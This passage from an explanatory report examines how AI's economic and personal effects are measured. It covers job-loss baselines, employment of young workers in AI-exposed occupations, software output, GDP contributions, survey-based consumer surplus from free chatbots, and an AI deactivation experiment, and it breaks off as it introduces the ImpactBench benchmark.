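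Researchers could run such a test without access to everyone's conversations. Both companies publish the wording of their classification questions, so anyone can already run them on WildChat and count the errors. For a more realistic check, the companies could ask users for permission to share some conversations. An independent team could classify a few thousand of them by hand and publish how often the model disagrees. Economists could then use those error rates to correct the 67% success rate.

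### People who don't use the product

Even with better classification, usage indexes would leave out people who are affected by AI without using it, such as a translator whose clients now ask Claude to translate. Anthropic has begun to survey the general public separately, including non-users, starting with a poll of 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025. But non-users have no usage data to link to their answers.

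## Jobs and output: how the baseline decides the verdict

Economists rely on payroll records and household surveys to judge AI's effect on jobs because these cover people whose work AI might change, whether or not they use it themselves. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the US labour market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. They calculated that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if growth had continued at its pre-pandemic pace. They also found that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy gained 4.4 million jobs. Irwin and Brown (2026) covered the report for the news site Axios under the headline *1m+ missing jobs*, which refers to the larger figure.

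### Three baselines for white-collar jobs

The US had about 32.6 million white-collar jobs in April 2023 and has about 31.9 million now, a loss of 700,000. For the other figure, the researchers extended the 2005 to 2019 growth trend to the present, which gives 33.4 million jobs. Reaching that level would have required adding 800,000 jobs since April 2023, so white-collar employment is now about 1.5 million below the trend.

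April 2023 was probably close to the peak of a hiring boom, and any count that starts at a peak shows a fall. The trend line avoids this problem but assumes that, without AI, office employment would have kept growing as it did before the pandemic.

Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, used a different trend and found twice as many missing jobs. His *Three Million Missing Jobs* extends the 2015 to 2019 growth rate, 1.9% a year, from December 2019 to early 2026. The years 2015 to 2019 were all good ones, whereas the period from 2005 to 2019 includes the financial crisis.

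The 1.5 million and 3 million figures differ partly because the analyses count different jobs. Levanon included everyone in finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services. His shortfall is about 8% of the trend, which implies that these industries have about 34.5 million jobs, 2.6 million more than the November report counted. The last two rows of the table use his figures to show the effect of the baseline alone.

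| Jobs counted | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 31.9 million white-collar jobs | April 2023 | 700,000 fewer |
| 31.9 million white-collar jobs | Trend of 2005 to 2019 | 1.5 million fewer |
| Levanon's 34.5 million | Trend of 2015 to 2019 (1.9% a year) | 3 million fewer |
| Levanon's 34.5 million | 1% a year since December 2019 | 1 million fewer |
| Levanon's 34.5 million | December 2019 | 1.1 million more |

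Levanon's shortfall changes by about 230,000 jobs for each tenth of a percentage point in the assumed growth rate, and it disappears at roughly 0.5% a year. Growth below 1.9% would not have been surprising even without AI, because the American workforce is ageing.

RAISE US has some reason to prefer a large number. It has more than $500 million to spend on worker education and training, and its partners include Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation, Amazon and Microsoft (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*). But its report used half of Levanon's figure, and the researchers warned that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed.

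The hiring boom explains the fall since April 2023 better than it explains the gap from the trend. If firms had only been undoing excess hiring, employment would have dropped back to the earlier trend and stopped there. Levanon adds that the information industry, the one closest to tech, accounts for less than a tenth of the jobs he estimates are missing, and that the gap is still widening.

AI explains the timing less well. Axios points out in *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) that white-collar industries began cutting jobs long before AI threatened widespread losses. Job postings for white-collar roles fell by 35.8% between early 2023 and early 2025, according to figures from analytics firm Revelio Labs reported by Quartz (2026). The AI models of those years were far weaker than today's, and most firms were only starting to use them. AI could well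 have kept hiring low after other causes had reduced it, but a trend line can't separate AI's effect from theirs.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

Researchers can compare groups of workers over the same months, rather than comparing workers with their own past, to remove the effect of anything that affects all the groups equally. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) did this in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* with records from ADP, a payroll company. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI can do or already does, and tracked employment by age from November 2022, when ChatGPT was released.

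Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by 10% in the other three. If the exposed occupations had kept pace, they would have 110 young workers for every 100 they had at the start. They have 89, which is 19% fewer. Older workers show no comparable gap. For example, employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.

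Earlier versions of the paper put the decline at 13% with data up to July 2025 and 16% with data up to September 2025, but those figures came from a regression that allowed for shocks to individual firms, so they are not directly comparable with this 19%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now prefer a simpler comparison, which gives 15% for July 2025. On that measure the gap widened by 4 percentage points in eleven months, rather than the 6 points suggested by the headline figures. They say that the new measure requires no modelling choices, but someone must still choose a measure of exposure, a starting month and a cut-off between the third and fourth groups.

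| Comparison for workers aged 22 to 25 | Result |
|---|---|
| Two most exposed groups, against their own level in November 2022 | 11% lower |
| Two most exposed groups, against the growth of the other three | 19% lower |
| Most exposed group against least exposed, since November 2022 | 18 points lower |
| The same, allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation | 9 points lower |
| Most exposed group against least exposed, since mid-2020 | About 30 points lower |

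The figure in the last row is so large because young workers in exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, when many of them could work from home. Their position relative to the least exposed group improved by about 13 points between 2018–2019 and mid-2020. It returned to its pre-pandemic level by late 2022, then kept falling to about 17 points below it. November 2022 is therefore a fair starting point, and the end of the pandemic boom can't account for most of the later decline.

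Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation makes more difference, halving the estimate. Which figure is right depends on why graduates are struggling. If the pandemic left them with weaker skills, the adjustment correctly removes an effect unrelated to AI. But if AI is good at what universities teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect.

The size of the economy-wide gap is also uncertain, because ADP's clients in this sample are mostly larger firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the most exposed young workers fell 13 points behind the least exposed in the ADP data but only 2 points behind in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the 2-point gap could be due to chance. The sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. They disagree about education, health and public administration, where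 exposed young workers did slightly worse in the ADP data but much better in the survey. The decline is therefore well supported for office industries, but the 19% figure should not be applied to young Americans in general.

### What counts as exposed

Brynjolfsson and colleagues' main exposure measure comes from Eloundou and colleagues (2024), whose *GPTs are GPTs* rated the tasks in each occupation. A task is exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. Tasks that would also need extra software built around the model count for half. Suppose a model could halve the time for three of an occupation's ten tasks by itself, and for four more with extra software. The occupation's score is 0.3 plus half of 0.4, or 0.5. It would be 0.3 if the four were left out and 0.7 if they counted fully, so an occupation could move between exposure groups without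 any change in the work.

These scores measure what AI could speed up, not what it replaces. A lawyer who drafts contracts in half the time might handle twice as many clients, or the firm might hire one fewer lawyer.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results with five other measures of exposure. In each case, employment of young workers fell by 10% to 13% in the most exposed group and grew in the least exposed groups. The result changed when they used the Anthropic Economic Index to separate tasks that people hand over to Claude from tasks they work on with it.

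Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 was about 10% lower in occupations where people hand over one standard deviation more work to Claude. In occupations where people work alongside Claude one standard deviation more, there was no clear difference for young workers, and employment of workers over 40 was about 2% higher. Someone who measured exposure only by work alongside Claude would conclude that young workers in exposed jobs were doing fine. The pattern is what one would expect if AI were replacing junior staff, but it depends on Claude's classification of conversations, which is not always reliable.

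Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, used the same index and got nearly the opposite result. The two, economists at the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using a threshold of 0.5 on the index. They found no effect on employment in exposed occupations but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues found falling employment among the young and little change in base pay.

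The employment results conflict less than they seem to, because Edlich and Slok did not look at young workers separately. In the ADP data too, employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4% for all ages combined, not far below the average of 6%.

The disagreement about pay is harder to resolve. The ADP figures leave out bonuses, overtime and tips, so they could miss a real decline. But Edlich and Slok found the largest effect among service workers, at 24.3%, and none among top earners, even though office workers use AI much more. Low-paid workers got unusually large pay rises just after the pandemic, so slower growth since then may partly be a return to normal.

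The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) now gives researchers an official set of categories. Adopting it would make their results easier to compare, though official categories can also be wrong.

### The Yale Budget Lab's search for disruption

The Budget Lab at Yale, working with the Brookings Institution, asks whether AI has disrupted the labour market as a whole. According to Workplace Insight's *Yale study finds little evidence that AI is taking people’s jobs*, the researchers use monthly government data from November 2022 onwards and compare changes in the workforce with those during earlier technological shifts, such as the arrival of personal computers and the internet. They also check whether the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI are changing, and whether unemployed people increasingly come from exposed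 jobs. According to NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived?*, the shares had stayed largely steady, and the data did not show unemployed people increasingly coming from exposed jobs.

The Lab's analysis of 14 October 2026 again found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

Both this result and the 19% shortfall can be right. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in November 2022. Those young, exposed workers are therefore at most 5.7% of all workers, and a 19% shortfall among them is at most about 1% of the workforce. A change of one percentage point over three and a half years is easy to miss in a monthly survey, especially if older workers in the same jobs are doing well. The Yale tracking is a good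 test of whether most workers face upheaval, which so far they don't, but it is poorly suited to detecting whether AI is hurting a small group.

### Jobs that nobody was fired from

When Anthropic interviewed firms in 2026, it found few layoffs but reduced hiring. Firms that talk to an AI company may not be typical, but payroll data show the same pattern. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers in exposed occupations have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs since 2022, and that the gap in employment comes from firms hiring fewer of them.

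A firm can shrink without appearing in any count of layoffs if it doesn't replace everyone who leaves. Suppose 120 of its 1,000 employees leave every year and it stops replacing a quarter of them. After three years it has about 9% fewer staff. This hurts applicants who would otherwise have been hired. In the US, most applicants who have never had a job can't claim unemployment benefits, so claims data miss them too. Layoffs may still matter for other workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a California study of benefit claims that found suggestive signs of more layoffs among exposed workers with degrees.

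A measure of hiring also needs a baseline. Private employers hired 26 workers per quarter for every 100 jobs in 2000 and 16.4 in 2025, according to the commentator Dror Poleg. Most of that slowdown happened before generative AI existed. The November report therefore compares industries. In those where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average. In the broader economy, it barely changed. The difference is small. If entry-level jobs normally made up 30% of postings, they would now make up between 27.6% and 29.1%.

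Two studies of recent graduates came closer to measuring what happened to people looking for work. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no spike in unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026 compared with previous summers, older graduates and young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate also showed no significant increase in 2026.

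By contrast, *Graduating into Disruption*, a Census Bureau working paper from September 2026, reports worse results for new graduates from the majors most exposed to AI. Their employment was initially 5 percentage points lower and their earnings 13% lower, partly because they had moved into lower-paying industries. These graduates are the most likely to be affected, but a rise in unemployment among them could disappear in Fairlie and Wu's average for all graduates. An accounting graduate who takes a job in a shop is also not counted as unemployed. A study of pay in accounting firms would not record that graduate's loss either, because those firms may pay the people they do hire as much as before.

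### More code, fewer products

If AI lets firms produce as much with fewer people, the gains should appear in their output. This is easiest to check in software, because developers' tools record every change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests, or proposed changes to the code, did double per developer, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise.

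Since the firm had told developers to produce more, the doubling may partly reflect Goodhart's law. A developer can meet the target by splitting one change into two, or by making changes that nobody needed. The steady share of reversals suggests that quality did not collapse, but developers have little reason to reverse a useless change that does no harm. The number of mistakes may also have doubled. If 2% of changes have to be reversed, a team that goes from 100 changes a month to 200 has to reverse four instead of two.

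Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). At those figures, each release involves more than twice as much coding activity as before.

Some of the extra code may have improved existing products without adding a release. Developers may also have been held up by work that AI speeds up less, such as reviewing code and deciding what to build. In either case, a company that reported only the 180% would greatly overstate what its customers got. Downloads are the closest of these measures to a benefit for customers, but people also download apps they never open.

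### Furman's estimate for GDP

Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under Barack Obama, estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres has so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the stock market boom that came with it. He called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

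These figures are much smaller than the sums technology companies are spending, because GDP counts only what a country produces. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $70 million on imported chips and equipment, the project adds $30 million to GDP. Using total investment instead would make AI's share of American growth look much larger. Even the $30 million may overstate the gain, since some of the builders and electricians would otherwise have worked on other projects. An estimate that allowed for this would compare the economy with one in which nobody had built the data centres.

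Furman's doubts about productivity also apply to the missing jobs. Levanon argues that output in white-collar industries has kept growing while employment has stalled, which fits the idea that AI is doing more of the work. It also fits the idea that firms hired too many people in 2021 and 2022 and then found they could manage without them.

### Which numbers describe people's lives

Of all these figures, the graduates' 13% fall in earnings is the most informative about people's lives. Low pay at the start of a career can affect when people leave home or start a family, and some never catch up. The payroll figures show fewer young people in certain jobs, but not what happened to the others. They may have moved into work they like, such as nursing, or they may be living with their parents and still applying for jobs after about 200 attempts, which would be a serious harm. A survey could find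 out, but very few of the studies here include questions about life satisfaction.

The output figures are weak evidence of how workers are faring. A developer who produces twice as many changes may be proud of them, or exhausted from checking code that someone else's AI wrote. GDP also doesn't show whether people gain from the data centres. Construction workers and suppliers earn money from them now, but most people will benefit only if the AI that runs in them is useful and affordable.

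Employers and shareholders may gain from lower staff costs even if nobody else does, and customers would gain if firms passed the savings on. To test whether customers gain, researchers would need to compare prices and waiting times at firms that use AI heavily with those at similar firms that don't.

### Separating AI from other causes

Each rival explanation predicts something different, so researchers can test them. If high interest rates had caused the decline in young workers' jobs, the decline should be largest in occupations that are sensitive to rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that their estimate barely changed when they controlled for this sensitivity. Their measure of sensitivity came from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it might miss an effect on office work. But the gap also kept widening after rates stopped rising.

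Remote work is a stronger rival explanation. New employees are harder to train over video calls, and the jobs people can do from home are often ones that AI can help with. Another team, using online professional profiles and job postings, found that controlling for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed that team's method as closely as they could with payroll data and still found a link. They suspect the results differ because the two teams used different data. Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence that graduates' unemployment was related to whether an occupation allows remote work.

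A more direct approach is to compare firms that adopt AI with firms that don't. ADP removes firms' identities from its records, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared states instead. Employment of the most exposed young workers fell by about 19% in the states where people use Claude most, and fell least where they use it least. This could be an effect of AI, but states with heavy use also tend to have more technology firms, which were cutting back anyway. ADP could help researchers compare firms by matching its records to data on which firms pay for AI before it removes their names.

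Firms that adopt AI early differ from other firms. A growing company may buy AI tools and hire more people at the same time, which would make AI look good for jobs. A trial could avoid this by offering free AI tools and training to 400 firms, with a random half starting two years later. Researchers would count how many people under 26 each group hired. They could also survey rejected applicants a year later about their work, pay and life satisfaction. The trial would miss any jobs lost at competitors that couldn't keep up, so researchers would also need national statistics.

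Until someone runs such a trial, researchers can at least choose their baselines before they see the results. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), where Brynjolfsson and colleagues work, now updates its main results monthly on a public dashboard. If it keeps the 19% measure unchanged and shows the shortfall from several starting dates, readers can tell whether a new figure reflects a change in young people's jobs or in the comparison. The Burning Glass Institute could likewise publish its estimate of missing jobs under both the 2005–2019 and 2015–2019 trends.

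## The money value of free AI services

Furman's estimate counts the building of data centres, but it leaves out most of what people gain from the free chatbots that run in them. GDP values a service at its price, so a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription adds $20 a month to consumer spending, while use of the free version adds nothing, even if it gives the same help. GDP can even fall when a chatbot helps people. If a couple use one to prepare their tax return instead of paying an accountant $300, they are $300 better off, but recorded output is $300 lower until they spend the money on something else.

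The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Avinash Collis try to measure this missing value. They estimate consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it, by asking users how much money they would accept to give up the product for a month. In a newspaper article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), they put the US consumer surplus from generative AI at about $97 billion in 2024. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google earned about $7 billion from generative AI in the US that year. *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025), a blog post about the same article, calculates that the surplus is about 0.33% of US GDP, which its author found surprisingly small.

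### The question and the calculation

The survey asks people whether they would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, for one month from the next morning for a sum of money. Each person sees one sum, chosen at random, and answers yes or no. This is easier than naming a price for something that has never had one. Subscribers would save their monthly fee by giving AI up, so the payment they need already reflects value beyond that fee.

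Collis, in *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI*, gives the answers from the survey of late 2024, which had 2,000 participants.

| Payment offered | Users who would take the money | Users who would rather keep AI |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 44.1% | 55.9% |
| $3 | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| $7 | 53.5% | 46.5% |
| $20 | 57.9% | 42.1% |
| $55 | 71.6% | 28.4% |
| $150 | 72.5% | 27.5% |
| $400 | 87.8% | 12.2% |

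About 44% of users would have given up every AI tool for a month for $1, and half would have done so for about $3.

The average is the area under the curve formed by the shares in the last column. Joining the shares with straight lines and stopping at $400 gives $98, the average Collis reports. He multiplied that by 82.3 million American users and 12 months to get $97 billion.

About half of the $98 average comes from the range between $150 and $400, where the survey tested no payments. If everyone whose minimum payment falls in that range would accept just over $150, the average would be $79 and the total $78 billion. If they would all require nearly $400, the average would be $117 and the total $116 billion.

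In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with two more online samples and payments of up to $500. They matched the samples to the US adult population by age, gender and ethnicity.

| | Late 2024 | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed per month | $98 | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median payment needed per month | About $3 | $3.39 | $11.48 |
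| US users | 82 million | 99 million | 115 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $97 billion | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The early medians are rough. A smaller survey of 502 people in December 2024 found a median of $0.52, and the 2026 paper reports the July 2025 median as $2.27 in one place and $3.39 in another.

The newest estimate, from Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, is $183 billion a year, based on a July 2026 survey of 2,000 people. Between July 2025 and March 2026, the total rose by $56 billion. Of that, $31 billion came from higher value per user at the original number of users, $20 billion from new users at the original value per user, and $5 billion from the two increases combined. Since March, growth has come from new users, while the average value per user has fallen slightly.

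### The total and the typical user

Suppose three people use a free chatbot and would have to be paid $5, $20 and $200 to give it up for a month. A year later, the company has made it better for programmers and worse for everyone else, and the three would have to be paid $2, $10 and $240.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $225 | $252 |
| Average | $75 | $84 |
| Median | $20 | $10 |

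The total and the average have risen by 12%, although two of the three users now get at most half as much from the chatbot as before. The median has fallen by half, but it would have fallen just as far even if the third user's gain had been ten times larger.

The real figures are almost as lopsided. In late 2024, the 27.5% of users who would have refused $150 accounted for about 93% of the total. In March 2026, 12% refused $500, the highest payment offered. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat them as willing to accept exactly $500, so this group contributes about $60 of the $124.50 average.

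The researchers call this cap conservative, and it is if these people meant their answers. If they would have needed $1,000 each, the national total would be about $255 billion instead of $172 billion. But some may have refused because they didn't believe the offer or disliked the idea of selling access to something they use. Without them, the average would be about $73 and the total about $101 billion.

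Nevertheless, Stanford HAI's widely read *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cited the $172 billion in the overview of its economy chapter as evidence that rapid uptake "is translating into real value". The overview would have been more informative if it had added that half of users would give up AI for a month in exchange for about $11.

The median isn't a better measure on its own, because it ignores large gains to a minority. A blind person who uses AI to read letters and labels might need far more than $500 to give it up. It is best to publish the whole curve, as with poverty lines, so that readers can see how many people gain a little and how many gain a lot.

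### Would people stand by their answers?

The surveys on generative AI asked hypothetical questions, so nobody had to give anything up. Collis reports that when researchers valued Facebook with real money at stake, the answers were 3.5 times as high as the hypothetical ones. If AI is similar, the estimates for AI are too low. But other studies have found that people overstate values when nothing is at stake, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues list this bias as a limitation.

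Whether a survey asks what people would pay for a service or what they would accept to give it up matters even more. *Social media, wasting time, and product traps* (Sunstein, 2026) describes a US survey in which Facebook users would pay $17.58 a month on average to use the site but would need $95.54 a month to stop. If the ratio were the same for AI, asking what people would pay would cut the $172 billion to about $32 billion.

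Asking how much people would accept to give up a service they already have measures what they would lose, while asking how much they would pay for it starts from a world without it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reasonably chose the first question because users already have AI. Sunstein also thinks that low offers to pay are partly a protest against charging for something that used to be free. But he doubts the high figures people give for what they would accept too, because people who are asked to sell something may not think about what else the money could buy.

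Consumer purchases give a partial check on these values. Using card payments by 174 million American consumers, Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) found in *Competition in Generative AI* that 2.9% were paying for at least one of the four big AI services in April 2026. Nearly all of them had plans that cost $30 a month or less. This is compatible with an average value of $124.50, because subscribers pay only for the improvement over a free version that is already good.

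But the card data suggest that the survey sample may not be representative. In March 2026 about a quarter of the AI users in the sample had a paid subscription. With 56% of adults using AI, that would mean 14% of adults had one, almost five times the share in the card data. Employers pay for some subscriptions, which would not show up on personal cards, but probably not for enough of them to explain the difference. If the survey platform attracts unusually keen users, the average value is too high, since regular users value AI much more than occasional ones do.

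### Richer users count for more

An extra dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. Suppose a cleaner and a surgeon get equally useful advice from a chatbot. The cleaner might give it up for $20, while the surgeon might want $200. Adding up these dollar values counts the surgeon's benefit as ten times the cleaner's.

In the American surveys, this problem seems to be smaller than expected. People with higher incomes were less likely to accept a given payment, but when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for how people used AI, the difference halved and was no longer statistically significant. This adjustment may remove too much, since richer people may use AI more partly because they have better-paid office jobs. Even so, how often someone uses AI predicts their answer far better than income does. Egan and colleagues likewise found only a moderate difference between income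 groups in who pays for AI. Consumers earning over $200,000 were 1.7 times as likely to have a subscription as those earning under $50,000, although they earn at least four times as much.

Differences between countries are larger. Collis estimates that ten digital goods create $2.5 trillion of value across a group of countries, including $1.29 trillion in the US and $13 billion in Romania. Users' valuations rise by about 0.68% for each 1% rise in a country's GDP per person, so people in a country twice as rich value these goods about 1.6 times as highly. Collis concludes that digital goods reduce inequality, because users in poorer countries gain more relative to their incomes. This is fair, but a global total in dollars would still give more weight to users in richer countries.

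Researchers could correct for this by giving each dollar a weight that falls with income. Suppose the three chatbot users earn $25,000, $50,000 and $200,000. If a dollar counts as $2 for the first user, $1 for the second and $0.25 for the third, their answers of $5, $20 and $200 become $10, $20 and $50. The richest user's share of the total falls from 89% to 63%. The surveys already ask about household income, so publishing a weighted total alongside the usual one would be easy. The choice of weights would be debatable, but so is the usual method of counting every dollar equally.

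### Paying people to have a better month

People may also demand money to give up something that makes them worse off. Hunt Allcott and colleagues tested this with 2,743 Facebook users, in an experiment that Sunstein describes. The median user wanted $100 to deactivate their account for a month. The researchers randomly chose half of the 61% who would accept less than $102 and paid them to deactivate, while the other half kept using Facebook as usual.

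People who left Facebook for a month were happier, more satisfied with their lives, less anxious and less depressed. The gains were small, about 25% to 40% of what people typically get from therapy. Yet the median payment they wanted for staying away another month was still about $86. A measure of consumer surplus would therefore count Facebook as a large benefit to these people, even though they reported feeling better without it.

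Sunstein offers several explanations. People may have stayed close to the figure they first thought of, or may not have connected their better mood with leaving Facebook. They may also want things that questions about mood don't measure. Those who left knew less about politics by the end, and someone might accept a little more anxiety to know what is going on and keep in touch with relatives. If this last explanation is right, the $86 isn't a mistake, and happiness is too narrow a test.

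People's attempts to limit their own use are better evidence of a mistake. In an experiment described by The Hamilton Project, researchers gave a random group of social media users an optional feature that limited their use. 89% used it without being paid to, and many were willing to pay to keep it afterwards. People who will pay for help cutting back are getting less out of a service than their usual behaviour suggests.

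#### Two weeks without AI

A similar experiment on AI, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues), appeared in November 2026. The researchers recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. They randomly assigned people to go without AI assistants for two weeks or one day, and blocked more than thirty assistants to enforce this. The experiment fills an important gap left by the 2025 MIT and OpenAI trial, which had no group without a chatbot.

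Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by about 0.10 standard deviations compared with the one-day group. That is a small effect, equivalent to less than a tenth of a point on the four-point loneliness scale in the earlier trial. People also met others in person more often and felt better supported. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have got from AI. But their mood, wider well-being and time spent working did not clearly change.

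A follow-up two weeks later found that the people who had gone without AI for longer were still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations, and felt more competent and more in control of their lives. Only 442 of the 625 answered, so people who enjoyed the break may be over-represented.

The results are much less negative for AI than the Facebook results are for social media, because the gains during the break were limited to people's social lives. They still show a downside that answers to the payment question probably don't reflect, because someone deciding whether to give up ChatGPT for $50 will think of the emails it writes, not of a colleague they would otherwise have asked for help.

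The experiment also provides little evidence about the people who value AI most, because participants had to be willing to stop using it for $40 a week, or about $170 a month. In the 2024 survey, more than a quarter of users would have refused $150, and they accounted for nearly all of the estimated consumer surplus. An experiment that offered them more could test whether their answers reflect unusually large benefits or unusually strong habits. It should also ask people before and after the break how much money they would need to stop using AI, as Allcott and colleagues did.

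### Products that people wish did not exist

People may also value a product only because everyone else has it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) tested this with more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked how much each student would need to be paid to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else stayed. They then asked the same question, but told students to assume that the other participants at their university had also been asked to leave in return for payment. Finally, they asked how much students would need to be paid, or would pay, to have all the participants leave, including themselves.

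The students had a reason to answer honestly, because the researchers promised to carry out the mass deactivation if they could recruit two thirds of the students at a university. Participants in the Instagram survey thought there was about a 45% chance of this happening. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results for TikTok.

| Four weeks without TikTok | Average answer |
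|---|---|
| Only the student leaves | Would need $55 |
| The student leaves when fewer others are on it | Would need $39 |
| All participating users leave | Would pay $24 |
| The same, including the views of non-users | Would pay $43 |

These answers are consistent if being the only person without TikTok is worse than either having it or nobody having it. Compared with a world without TikTok, the average user is $24 worse off, and someone who quit while everyone else stayed would be $79 worse off because they would miss what others were doing. The $55 difference is what users ask to be paid to quit. The usual method therefore counts TikTok as a $55 benefit, even though the average user would be $24 better off if it didn't exist.

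About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have been better off if the platform did not exist. The most common reason these users gave for staying was fear of missing out. Students in the same type of experiment put a large positive value on map apps, so the result does not just reflect a dislike of technology.

#### A trap for parents

Using a chatbot to mend a tap is more like using a map than using TikTok, because the repair works equally well whether or not the neighbours use AI. A chatbot is more like TikTok when people use it to compete. If two job applicants both use AI to polish their letters, neither gains an advantage over the other, but each would have to be paid to stop while the other continued.

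In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) asked roughly 2,000 parents of teenagers in the US, Canada and Britain the most they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription for their child, worth $60, if 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. One parent in a hundred actually received either the subscription or money, depending on their answer.

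Parents offered about $1.83 more for every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of other teenagers using AI. Their offers rose by more than 60% as that share went from 20% to 80%. So when 80% of other teenagers use AI, at least three eighths of what parents would pay is due to others having it.

The researchers also told half the parents about a study in which pupils with unrestricted AI did nearly 20% worse on a later test without it. This made parents much more pessimistic about AI's effect on their children's skills but barely changed what they would pay. It raised the share who would prefer no student to use AI from 44% to 57%. In a second version that did not mention AI's short-term benefits, the warning reduced demand somewhat more.

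Competition explains the result better than the possibility that parents took other families' use as a sign that AI is good. In further experiments, telling parents that more teenagers used AI did not clearly improve their opinion of it or weaken their support for a ban. However, parents choosing a subscription for a child's schoolwork are not typical AI users. The TikTok figures show that the app makes the average student worse off, but this experiment doesn't show the same about AI and the average family, because the researchers did not ask parents to pay for a ban.

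Almost half of the users in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' March 2026 survey used AI for work, where competition may matter just as much. Researchers could ask employees of a large company the same three questions the students were asked. If employees would need $100 to give up AI while their colleagues kept it, but only $20 if all their colleagues gave it up too, most of the $100 would reflect pressure to keep up.

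### What the payments leave out

Payment surveys measure how much people value AI, which usage figures can't. A usage index counts the 44% of people who would have given up AI for a dollar in the same way as those who would have refused $400. Return visits to ChatGPT have a similar flaw, because people give up nothing to come back. Choosing between AI and money makes people compare AI with the other things they want. Repeating the question every few months also helps detect changes, such as the slight fall in value per user in mid-2026.

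Estimates of the money value of free AI services would become less reliable if companies tried to raise them. An AI assistant that stores someone's documents, contacts and years of conversations would be harder to give up even if its answers got worse. Bursztyn and colleagues argue that social media platforms can similarly increase demand by making life harder for people who aren't on them.

Like the usage indexes, the surveys leave out people who don't use AI. Even among users, they miss any harm that would remain if the person gave up AI. Suppose a translator has lost $1,000 a month because clients now use AI, and she uses it herself to finish her remaining work faster. She might accept as little as $100 to give it up for a month, since doing so would not bring the clients back. The survey would record a benefit of $100 for someone who is $900 a month worse off.

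## ImpactBench: scoring AI models for their effect on users

ImpactBench scores how an AI model treats its users and presents the results as an "AI Nutrition Label". It tests models on simulated users, so a developer could run it before releasing a model, whereas payment surveys depend on people who have already used AI for a while. The MIT Media Lab launched ImpactBench in October 2026 with the University of Southern California, the University of California, Berkeley, and the Psychology of Technology Institute.

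### Why measure before harm occurs

Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* that most evidence about AI's effects on people arrives only after the harm or benefit has happened. Meanwhile, most benchmarks measure whether a model can do a task, such as writing a mathematical proof. The Center for Humane Technology, which spent years on the risks of social media, similarly argues that a generation had grown up with social media by the time the evidence on it was strong enough to act on.

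Another reason is that it takes months to find out how a model affects people's lives, and developers may have replaced the model by then. GPT-5.6 Luna is one of the ten models in the benchmark, and OpenAI already had a GPT-6 version of Luna in the month the benchmark came out.

The drawback of testing early is that nobody has yet seen how the model affects people, so the testers have to rely on earlier research to decide which behaviours are good or bad for users.

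### From an expert's claim to a verdict

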